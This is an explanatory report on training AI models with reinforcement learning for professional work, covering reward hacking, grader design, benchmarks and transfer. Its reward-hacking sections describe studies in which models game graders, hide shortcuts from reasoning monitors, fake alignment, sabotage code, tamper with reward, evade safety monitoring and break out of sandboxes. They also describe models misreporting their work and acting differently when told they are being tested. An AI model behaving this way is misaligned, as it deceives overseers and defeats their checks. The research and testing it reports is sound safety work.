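The obvious response to cheating is to penalise it, but a developer can penalise only the cheating that it detects. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses what this does to a model's incentives. In a simple version of the argument, finishing the task earns 1 point, the model finishes with probability $s_h$ if it follows the rules and $s_v$ if it breaks them, and a monitor detects violations with probability $d$ and deducts $P$ points. Breaking the rules pays if

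$$s_v - dP > s_h, \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{s_v - s_h}{P}$$

Suppose the model finishes a task 40% of the time honestly and 90% of the time by cheating, and the penalty for getting caught is 1. Cheating earns more reward than honesty as long as the monitor catches less than half of it. If the monitor catches 60%, honesty earns more, but the model can raise its reward either by stopping cheating or by learning to cheat in ways the monitor catches less often. Baum argues that more training can therefore make a model less safe.

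A larger penalty helps, because at $P = 5$ cheating raises the expected reward only if the monitor catches less than 10% of it. But monitors also flag honest work by mistake, and heavily penalizing the model in those cases could teach it to avoid difficult tasks, much as Chow's model stopped answering.

Google has described a case in which a penalty for shortcuts changed what a model wrote more than what it did. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to look for cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run that accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model. Figures for the run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

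Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so someone searching the reasoning for such words would have wrongly concluded that the problem had shrunk.

If the signs of cheating fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, it took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The shortcuts it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so the penalty did little to discourage even the mentioned ones. In a comparable run where the reward couldn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

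Even without such a penalty, the reasoning isn't a complete record. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a finding by Kunvar Thaman that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. These justifications are a useful warning sign, which is a good reason not to train them away. Anthropic also found that mistakes in its training software had caused some runs to reward or penalise written reasoning.

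### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Learning to cheat on training tasks could also change how a model behaves elsewhere, which is a more serious worry than padded memos. Hubinger (2025) and others at Anthropic and Redwood Research tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They took a pre-trained model, used documents or instructions to teach it about ways to cheat, and then trained it on programming environments that Anthropic had used for its own models.

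The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, but it also began to do things that the training had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had malicious goals, and reasoned about harmful goals of its own. When it acted as a programming agent, it tried to sabotage work, including the code for the study itself.

Ordinary safety training, which rewards chat replies that people prefer, made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in agentic work, according to Particle News' *Anthropic study ties reward hacking to broad misalignment*. A developer that tested the model only in chats would have thought the problem was solved.

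A remedy called inoculation prompting worked better. When the instructions during training said that cheating was acceptable, misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The usual explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns to act as a rule-breaker in general, and that permission to cheat prevents this. Inoculation prompting doesn't improve the quality of the work, so a developer who wants good credit memos still has to fix the grader.

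Later work supports the main finding but suggests the remedies are less reliable. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misbehaviour again rose when models began to cheat, but not in models that never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompting again kept misbehaviour close to the level of models that hadn't cheated. Training a model on documents saying that cheating is compatible with good behaviour didn't protect it, even though the model came to express that belief and defended it in debate. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide the misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

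In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test on a much stronger model. It trained an Opus-class model, one of its larger kinds, on 80 real environments that earlier models had cheated in or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its restricted computer system, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Qi, Wright and colleagues report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the model never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack before this training.

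This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that training on exploitable environments can cause serious misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much of this training it takes, because Anthropic chose all 80 environments for their flaws, while a normal training run contains mostly sound ones. Anthropic suspects that leftover flaws contributed to incidents in July, when Claude models being tested for hacking ability gained unauthorised access to real computers. It doesn't think they were the only cause.

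It is also unclear how far this applies to office work. The 2025 experiment used programming tasks, where cheating often means deliberately tampering with a test. A model that learns to write long memos with too many disclaimers may never represent this as breaking a rule. If so, there is less reason to expect it to start sabotaging things. The fake reconciliation is closer to the programming cases, because the model would have to conceal something to get the reward.

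### Testing the graders

Because exploitable environments can do this much harm, developers try to find the flaws before training a model on them. Barber and Denain's interviewees said this takes many rounds, and Anthropic's experience suggests why. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month and reviewed the whole collection. It found problems in over 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks, wrong settings and exploitable rewards, and reinstated those environments only after repairing them. Anthropic had already worked on this problem for more than a year, so newer suppliers may well have a higher rate of flawed environments.

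A developer can also plant a flaw on purpose. Detecting cheating usually requires a person or a model judge, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to programming tasks whose use software can detect automatically. This gives a reliable count for the planted loopholes, but not for flaws that nobody knows about.

When testing does reveal a flaw, a specific repair can work well. *AdvancedIF* trained a better judge, raising its agreement with people from 0.656 to 0.728, and added two criteria that told the judge to look for attempts to mislead it. *AdvancedIF* reports that this fully solved the self-praise problem in its experiments. The repair addressed a trick that had already been seen, and the model could still have found others.

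### Keeping a separate judge for evaluation

The Scale AI study is the best evidence for using different judges in training and evaluation. In all four runs, the training judge's score ended at or near its highest, so a developer relying on it would have seen no reason to stop. In the runs with the weak judge, the panel's score had peaked much earlier. Using the panel only at checkpoints also costs far less than using it to score every attempt.

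A separate judge that uses the same rubric as the training judge can reveal that judge's errors but not what the rubric leaves out, so a developer also needs some evaluation without the rubric. The new judge may also share the training judge's biases. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to follow instructions with a bonus for self-praise, it scored 23.7 on a strict test of instruction-following, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without the bonus. But on a general test that uses a model judge to compare answers, the model trained with the bonus scored 10.5 and the model trained without it scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge in that test favored the same habits.

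### Having people read the attempts

Chow found the meaningless characters by reading logs, and a small sample is often enough to find such problems. If a model cheats in 5% of attempts, someone who reads 60 random attempts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At ten minutes each and $100 an hour, this costs $1,000, far less than having people grade every attempt. If the model cheats in only 0.5% of attempts, the reader would need about 600 for the same chance, which would cost about $10,000.

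This assumes that the reader recognises cheating. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. The forum user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, nearly made the same mistake. peralice first relied on the description that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gave of its solutions, and thought that a grader had wrongly flagged the model for cheating. The numbers in the model's code turned out to be different from the ones it had described. A reader auditing a financial model therefore has to open the spreadsheet as well as read the summary.

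### Stopping early

If a model improves for a while and then starts exploiting the judge, a developer can keep the version from before the decline. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview when it discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

Knowing when to stop training is difficult. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing it. When the gap stops shrinking, the model has probably stopped learning anything useful.

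In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping at the signal's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while following the training judge lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. So the signal is accurate, but following the training judge lost little in these runs anyway. Because the signal measures progress towards the rubric, it can keep rising while the answers get worse if the rubric rewards long lists of facts.

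### Whether newer models still cheat

These defences may be having some effect. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. peralice found something similar on a benchmark that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%.

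But peralice also added one line to an environment where Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, some of the improvement on such tests comes from models noticing that they are being tested, which would make planted loopholes less useful for measuring how often models cheat. Anthropic also said in September that its audits before release hadn't shown misalignment as severe as the July incidents revealed. On an ordinary programming task whose grader had an accidental flaw, Fable 5.2 did exploit the flaw.

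## Does training on work-like tasks make models better at real work?

The small models trained on *WorkGenesis* and *WorkFactory* tasks became much better at office assignments, but they learned by imitating a stronger model, so these results don't show what reinforcement learning would have added. Measuring that requires training the same model with and without reinforcement learning, then testing both versions on assignments neither has seen. Hardly anyone has published such a comparison for office work.

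### What a thousand practice tasks added

The clearest example is *Agent-R²*, by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026). They created 4,000 tasks by having a language model read web pages for signs of office work, find public files that suited the work, and write a request and a rubric of about 15 criteria. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 completed the tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate Opus's trajectories on 3,000 of them, then trained it on the other 1,000 using GRPO, with four attempts at each task. A model judge scored the deliverables against the rubric, and attempts without a deliverable got 0.

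Pan and colleagues tested the versions on GDPval's 220 public assignments.

| Training | GDPval score | Attempts that produced a deliverable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 86.8% |
| Imitation, 3,000 tasks | 45.3 | 78.2% |
| Imitation, 4,000 tasks | 45.5 | – |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without rubric rewards | 49.5 | – |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with rubric rewards | 51.0 | 90.9% |

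As extra examples to imitate, the last 1,000 tasks added 0.2 points. As tasks to practise on, they added 5.7.

The rubrics were responsible for only a small part of this gain, since reinforcement learning without them already added 4.2 points. Imitation had taught the model to work longer, raising its average number of tool calls per task from 7 to 39, but the model also ended more often without a deliverable. Reinforcement learning then raised the completion rate from 78.2% to 90.9%. If an attempt without a deliverable scores zero on the test, as it did in training, then finished work averaged 45.3/0.782 ≈ 57.9 after imitation and 51.0/0.909 ≈ 56.1 after reinforcement learning. Finishing more often could therefore account for the whole gain.

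That probably goes too far. The tasks that the model newly finished may have been harder, which would pull the average down. When both versions finished a task, the version with reinforcement learning won the comparison more often. And when each version got up to three tries at producing a deliverable, a gap of 4.1 points remained, down from 5.7.

Training also made some bad habits rarer. When the untrained model hit an error while building a deliverable, it wrote the file without fixing the error 55% of the time. Imitation cut this to 16% and reinforcement learning to 11%. The untrained model almost never reopened a finished file to check it, but both trained versions did so more than 90% of the time. On OfficeQA, which tests models on locating hard-to-find figures in office documents, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 11.4% with imitation and to 14.8% with reinforcement learning.

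Pan and colleagues used a different judge for testing than for training, and its scores barely changed when it graded the same deliverables three times. This check repeated only the judging, so we don't know how much the 5.7-point gain would vary between training runs. A gain of this size isn't guaranteed elsewhere. In *CompoWorld*, reinforcement learning after imitation barely raised a larger model's scores on outside benchmarks.

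### Trials with an insurer and a law firm

Chan, Kalmath and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI describe two trials on clients' own work in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops*. Scale AI sells this kind of training to companies, so it has an interest in showing that the training works.

The first client was a global insurance company whose staff ask questions about its financial data. The model has to turn each question into a query in SQL, the standard database language. Experts wrote 506 examples to match the questions people ask, and the reward depended on whether the model's query returned the right result. Training raised accuracy from 18.8% to 40.6%. The best trained model scored 46.9%, while a Qwen coding model with 480 billion weights and no special training scored 21.9%.

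All four percentages are multiples of 1/32, so the test may have had only 32 or 64 questions. If it had 64, the trained model got 26 right instead of 12, which is unlikely to be luck. If it had 32, the model got 13 right instead of 6, which could be luck. Either way, the trained model still got more than half of the queries wrong, so an analyst would have to check every one.

For a global law firm, Scale AI trained models to answer questions about 30 contracts of 20 to 100 pages each. Lawyers wrote or verified about 4,000 question-answer pairs. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 17 to 29 points, depending on the model, and beat training them to imitate GPT-5 on the same data by about 10 points. The best trained model scored 83.6%, against 79.6% for GPT-5. The largest difference was on questions that the contract didn't answer. The trained model recognised 79% of these, GPT-5 recognised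 51%, and the model trained by imitation recognised 5% and made up answers to the rest. Chan and colleagues suspect that imitation failed here because only 5% of its examples were unanswerable, but reinforcement learning used equally skewed data.

This trial also shows how inaccurate a training score can become. In the first version of the environment, the model learned to end its answers with a sentence saying that the question was unanswerable, formatted to look like part of the judge's instructions. Chan and colleagues then rewrote those instructions to block the trick and scored the same models again.

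| Model | Original judge | Rewritten judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model at step 100 | 71% | 56% |
| Trained model at step 300 | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 73% |

Between steps 100 and 300, the model's apparent accuracy rose by 19 points, which would have looked like a great success on its own, but its accuracy under the rewritten judge fell by 24 points.

The law firm's data also offers evidence on whether faulty tasks harm training. When Chan and colleagues left 500 invalid questions in a training set with 2,750 good ones, the model trained by reinforcement learning was 5 points less accurate after 1,000 steps, a substantial loss given that only 15% of the data was faulty. In *WorkFactory*, by contrast, a model could learn a lot by imitation even from badly flawed assignments. This difference fits the suspicion that a wrong answer key does more harm when it sets the reward than when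 the model learns by imitation.

Both trials trained and tested models on one client's work, as did Chow's autocomplete project. They are good evidence for the job-by-job version of the proposal, but a model trained to answer questions about a firm's contracts may be no better at drafting one.

### How benchmarks score professional work

Broader claims rest on benchmarks, whose criteria for success differ considerably. The full GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. In the original method, experts compare a model's deliverable with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

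Researchers report at least three different measures as GDPval results. One is the share of comparisons with professionals' work that the model wins or ties. *WorkGenesis* and *WorkFactory* report Elo ratings. *Agent-R²* reports average rubric scores, with 51.0 for a 4-billion-parameter model and 72.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. A rubric score of 51.0 doesn't mean that the model matched professionals half the time.

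The original comparison also measures models against professionals who worked without AI, which fewer professionals now do. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared the open-weight model GLM 5.2 with experts who used AI and with experts who worked alone. The model matched or beat the experts who used AI only about half as often as it matched or beat those who worked alone. The exact ratio is uncertain because a model judged the deliverables, and it agreed with human experts on 23 of the 32 comparisons that they also assessed.

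The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the agent's work to be at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best agent managed 2.5% in the original tests. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models automate substantially more.

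JobBench and APEX-Agents, the other tests on which the *WorkGenesis* model improved, also cover professional work.

*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest rule for passing. An attempt must meet every criterion in a rubric that typically has around 50. The 130 assignments, in healthcare and finance, would take a professional about 15 hours on average. The requests average 49 words in healthcare and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval, and don't explain where to look. They come with 20 or more files, while a typical GDPval assignment has one.

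In one finance task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out today. Someone has entered a share price quoted in South African cents as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol missed this error. It recommended holding the reports because of two smaller pricing errors totaling $132,000, and wrote that it had found no other reason to hold them.

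In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, passing 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. GPT-6 Astra passed 11.6% and 21.5%. The median pass rate among 30 model configurations was 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

### Partial credit and a missed deadline

A case from the tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows how a nearly complete answer can fail a client. Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether she should sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna would meet this requirement on both dates, but she will stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale is delayed past then. Anthropic's Opus identified this deadline in all five of its attempts,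 while OpenAI's Astra did so in none of its five.

Suppose the rubric has 40 criteria and an answer meets all of them except the one about the deadline. With partial credit, it scores 97.5%. If Anna then sells too late and loses an exclusion she would have used in full, she would owe an extra $37,500 at a 15% tax rate.

The tax edition is more lenient than the other two because an attempt passes if it meets 95% of the criteria, so this imaginary answer would pass. Even so, the highest-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8% of attempts, followed by Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. With five attempts at each of the 50 tasks, these are 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better.

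Long rubrics make the two kinds of score diverge even when no single criterion is hard. If a model meets each criterion with probability $q$, independently of the others, it meets all $K$ of them with probability

$$P = q^K$$

With 50 criteria, a model that meets 90% of them on average would pass 0.5% of the time, and one that meets 95% would pass 7.7% of the time. To pass 24% of the time, a model would have to meet about 97%.

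Real failures aren't independent, though, as the scores for Claude Opus 5.5 show. The last column gives the formula's prediction for a model that passes 24% of attempts on 50 criteria.

| Standard | Healthcare | Finance | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every criterion met | 24.7% | 23.9% | 24% |
| At most one criterion missed | 37.8% | 32.9% | 59% |
| At least 90% of criteria met | 62.4% | 58.3% | More than 99% |

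About 40% of attempts meet fewer than 90% of the criteria, whereas nearly all would reach 90% if the model's misses were scattered at random. This is probably because one early mistake can make the model miss many criteria at once. In another finance task, Grok 4.6 used sales forecasts that added customers' returns instead of subtracting them. This inflated its earnings figures, and it recommended borrowing for a new store even though, on the corrected figures, the company would have broken its loan agreement.

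Relaxing the standard therefore admits both attempts that are sound apart from a trivial omission and attempts that, like the advice to Anna, lack the one thing that mattered. Finley and colleagues don't weight the criteria by importance, so both kinds fail the strict standard and pass the relaxed one.

The strict score is also harsher than it looks. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a deliverable meets, a deliverable that meets all 50 of its criteria will pass only 61% of the time. At a 2% error rate, it will pass 36% of the time. Finley and colleagues give no pass rate for human professionals, so it isn't clear how often an experienced accountant would meet every criterion. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was made by Anthropic, whose models lead the rankings. Yes-or-no criteria leave less room for favouritism than a choice between two essays, but using a second judge from another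 developer would be an easy way to check for it.

Which score is more useful depends on how the work will be used. Someone who plans to check and finish it can save time with a draft that is 90% right. In Zeinali and colleagues' comparison, experts spent about 23% less time on an assignment when they used AI. Someone who wants to send the work straight to a client needs to know how often it is completely right.

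### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure this by giving six models 11 tasks based on its own operations, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that "a 65% score is still a failed task", because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of those deliverables if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met the easier criteria. For example, in a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.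 Its report might have earned points for structure and analysis, but anyone who relied on it would have been misled.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, again, none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

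If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in about a month, while the number of tasks a model could take over stayed at zero. That number is zero partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. Before the October round, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks makes sense for a test of what remains difficult, but a count of solved tasks will then understate progress.

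The study covers one organisation's work, graded by people who do that work, and most companies don't study AI. Its advantage is that Epoch AI applied a standard it already used for people and had little reason to make the tasks easy for a machine to grade.

### When practice tasks resemble the test

A company that looks at a GDPval score wants to know how well a model will do the company's own work, and it treats the benchmark's assignments as a sample of what professionals do. The score is weaker evidence of how the model will do on that work if the developer has built training tasks to resemble those assignments.

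GDPval and the training tasks are both supposed to resemble paid work, so some similarity between them is unavoidable and even desirable. It becomes a problem when they share features that most jobs lack. GDPval requests are long and explicit, and 75% of the assignments come with at most one file. A model could raise its score by becoming excellent at following a detailed brief about one attachment, but it might still struggle when a colleague sends two sentences and a folder of 25 files. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when the requests left out where to find the data and how to approach the problem.

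In *Agent-R²*, Pan and colleagues trained models by imitation on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, then tested them on GDPval and on 100 new tasks made by the same software that made the training tasks.

| Training tasks | New tasks from the same software (out of 100) | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.4 | 32.4 |
| 1,000 | 48.6 | 43.3 |
| 2,000 | 50.7 | 44.9 |
| 4,000 | 61.7 | 45.5 |

Training on 4,000 tasks instead of 1,000 added 13.1 points on tasks that resembled the training data and 2.2 points on GDPval. The two tests may differ in difficulty, so the gap isn't a precise measure. But if the researchers had tested the model only on tasks from their own software, they would have greatly overestimated how much the extra data helped with assignments written by people.

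Pan and colleagues also looked for overlap between their training tasks and GDPval. They found no shared files, and the average GDPval request was slightly less similar to the closest training request than to the closest other GDPval request. This kind of check can rule out copying, but it can't show whether a model has learned the conventions of a type of test, such as the spreadsheet layout graders prefer.

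Developers have good reason to look at where their models lose points on benchmarks and train on similar tasks. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes how one developer, Apodex, does this. Apodex trains models for long professional assignments, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with files, search and code. Its staff sort benchmark errors into gaps in the model's abilities, and a software pipeline turns those gaps into new training tasks. Apodex does the same with failures on real tasks and with user feedback, so this isn't simply training for the test. If the model does badly at reconciling two ledgers, practising reconciliation is sensible. But after that practice, its next score on the benchmark will be weaker evidence about the other skills the benchmark was meant to sample.

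The companies that make the tests often also supply training tasks. Surge AI makes DAYJOB and sells training data, and Scale AI helped develop the Remote Labor Index. Each public DAYJOB assignment includes a request, a workspace, and a grader that returns the fraction of criteria met, which is everything reinforcement learning needs. Finley and colleagues ask developers not to train on the assignments, mark them with a string that makes leaks easier to detect, and have withheld 30 of the 80 finance tasks from the public release. A lab could respect these safeguards and still order thousands of similar tasks from the same supplier.

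Its models might then learn that a short, casual request usually hides a serious problem. That would help on DAYJOB, and sometimes at work, but in an ordinary week most fund reports are fine, and a model that raises an alarm about each of them would be tiresome to work with. DAYJOB partly guards against this. For example, a model fails the fund task if it treats a correctly priced holding as a reason to delay the reports.

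### What frontier scores can and can't show

The newest models are clearly better at professional work than their predecessors. Four pairs of closely related models on DAYJOB show how large the improvement is.

| Older and newer model | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 | 8.4% → 24.7% | 11.3% → 23.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 5.6% → 9.6% | 9.0% → 19.8% |
| Grok 4.6 and 4.7 | 2.8% → 8.4% | 12.8% → 14.5% |
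| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | 1.6% → 3.6% | 5.5% → 9.3% |

Labs have spent heavily on work-like tasks, but it is hard to tell how much practice on them contributed to these gains, because a new model usually differs from the old one in its pre-training, its reinforcement learning and the amount of computing it uses for each attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model's abilities to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. OpenAI also reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. These results show that Astra is better and faster on the test, but not how much of the improvement came from practice on customer records or online forms.

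Even if reinforcement learning produced the whole improvement, the gains may have come from tasks other than office work, such as programming. A model that learned from programming to rerun its calculations and read error messages might catch a wrong exchange rate without ever having practised fund accounting. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model the same way, except that only one copy's training includes office tasks. Pan and colleagues could run such controls because their model has 4 billion weights and their reinforcement learning used only 1,000 tasks. Repeating a full run would cost a leading lab far more, and competitors would learn from the published result.

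Which model is ahead also depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's own work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, though they found it bad at software engineering. They criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy and prefer fields where the strongest models are likely to matter most.

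Nair's "peaky" models would produce uneven results like these if the two companies had trained them on different kinds of work. Differences in the graders and the choice of tasks could also produce them, and outsiders don't know what work either model was trained on.

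## Do the gains carry over to work that was not trained on?

The more a model's gains carry over to untrained tasks, the fewer tasks a developer has to build training examples for. O\*NET lists roughly 18,000 job tasks. Suppose a model needs 100 examples for each, at $1,000 per example. With no transfer, the examples would cost 18,000 × 100 × $1,000 = $1.8 billion. If training on one task also taught the model ten others, and the developer could choose tasks whose benefits never overlapped, it would need examples for only 18,000/11 ≈ 1,640 tasks, costing about $164 million.

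No developer could choose that well, because nobody knows in advance which tasks help which. If it picked at random, the share of tasks covered after $n$ picks would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{11}{18{,}000}\right)^n$$

Reaching 95% would then take about 4,900 tasks and cost $490 million, which is still far less than $1.8 billion.

Automatically built tasks might cost only about $12 each. At that price, the full set would cost $22 million, even if gains did not transfer to other tasks. Transfer would still matter for work that nobody can turn into a training task, such as negotiating with a real supplier.

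### A thousand research tasks

In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) report gains on tests that look quite unlike their training tasks. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a larger model on 1,000 tasks, then applied GRPO. The tasks were 300 research questions, 100 long articles, and 200 tasks each on science, health and pharmacology. For most versions of the model, a language model first researched each question and wrote a rubric from what it found.

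The model was then given three multiple-choice tests. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Rubrics used in reinforcement learning | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| Supplied with the training data | 54.3 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| Written by GPT-5 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 |
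| Written by Gemini | 57.3 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| Written by the model itself, third round | 55.8 | 78.0 | 85.3 |

Reinforcement learning raised nine of the twelve scores and lowered three. With GPT-5's rubrics, the model gained 3.2 points on GPQA but lost 1.5 on MMLU.

Many of these changes could be chance. Each test had at most 400 questions, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2 points. When Mei and colleagues retested the model trained on its own rubrics with 100, 400 and 800 questions, it scored 51.0, 54.3 and 52.7 on GPQA, against 50.8 for the model before reinforcement learning. The models could also search a fixed collection of relevant documents. With live web search instead, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 78.0 to 73.8, the same as the imitation-only model got with the fixed collection. (That model might have done worse with live search too, but nobody tested it.)

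The tests were also closer to the training than they look, because 600 of the 1,000 training tasks were about science or medicine. The model was largely trained to write researched answers and then tested on related subjects with multiple-choice questions. That is a real change, but much smaller than going from bookkeeping to contract review.

Work can be unfamiliar in several ways, and good results with one kind of change don't guarantee good results with another.

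| What changes | Example for a model that has practised the revenue table |
|---|---|
| The instance | Another company's sales file |
| The tools | The same table in unfamiliar accounting software |
| The occupation | Reviewing a contract |
| The length | Closing the quarter's books |
| The check | A memo on why the northern region fell behind |

### New instances and new tools

The gains carry over well to new instances of the same kind of task. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, split the tasks in five simulated environments into easy and hard ones. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only the easy tasks in the online shopping environment, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

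They also trained the model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five. The environments were the shop (WebShop), a search-based quiz (SearchQA), a Minecraft crafting game (TextCraft), household chores described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). Bold marks the training environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
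| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere, or about 8% as much. If training on one job task improved ten others by 8% as much, the total improvement would equal that from training on about 1.8 tasks separately, rather than 11 if the gains carried over fully. The $1.8 billion cost would then fall only to about $1 billion for the same total improvement.

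Some of the individual effects behind the average are large. Training on the quiz raised the shopping score by 18.5 points, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Training in the grid world lowered the shopping score by 18.3 points. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. A workplace simulation that gives more help than real software could have the same effect.

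This is fairly good evidence for Nair's claim that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise much beyond its training distribution. But the same study is more encouraging for the job-by-job version of the proposal. When Xi and colleagues trained the shopping model on the crafting game as well, it learned the game and its shopping score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. So a developer may be able to train a model on one job after another without making it much worse at the earlier ones.

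These environments are simple compared with paid work. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used a simulated seller of computer parts, with 23 tools and over 2,500 records of customers, orders and products. They trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model, on 1,000 customer-support tasks with GRPO. Its pass rate rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on 150 held-out tasks from the same company. It also rose from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks across 32 applications, and from 68.7% to 76.1% on another simulation of retail support.

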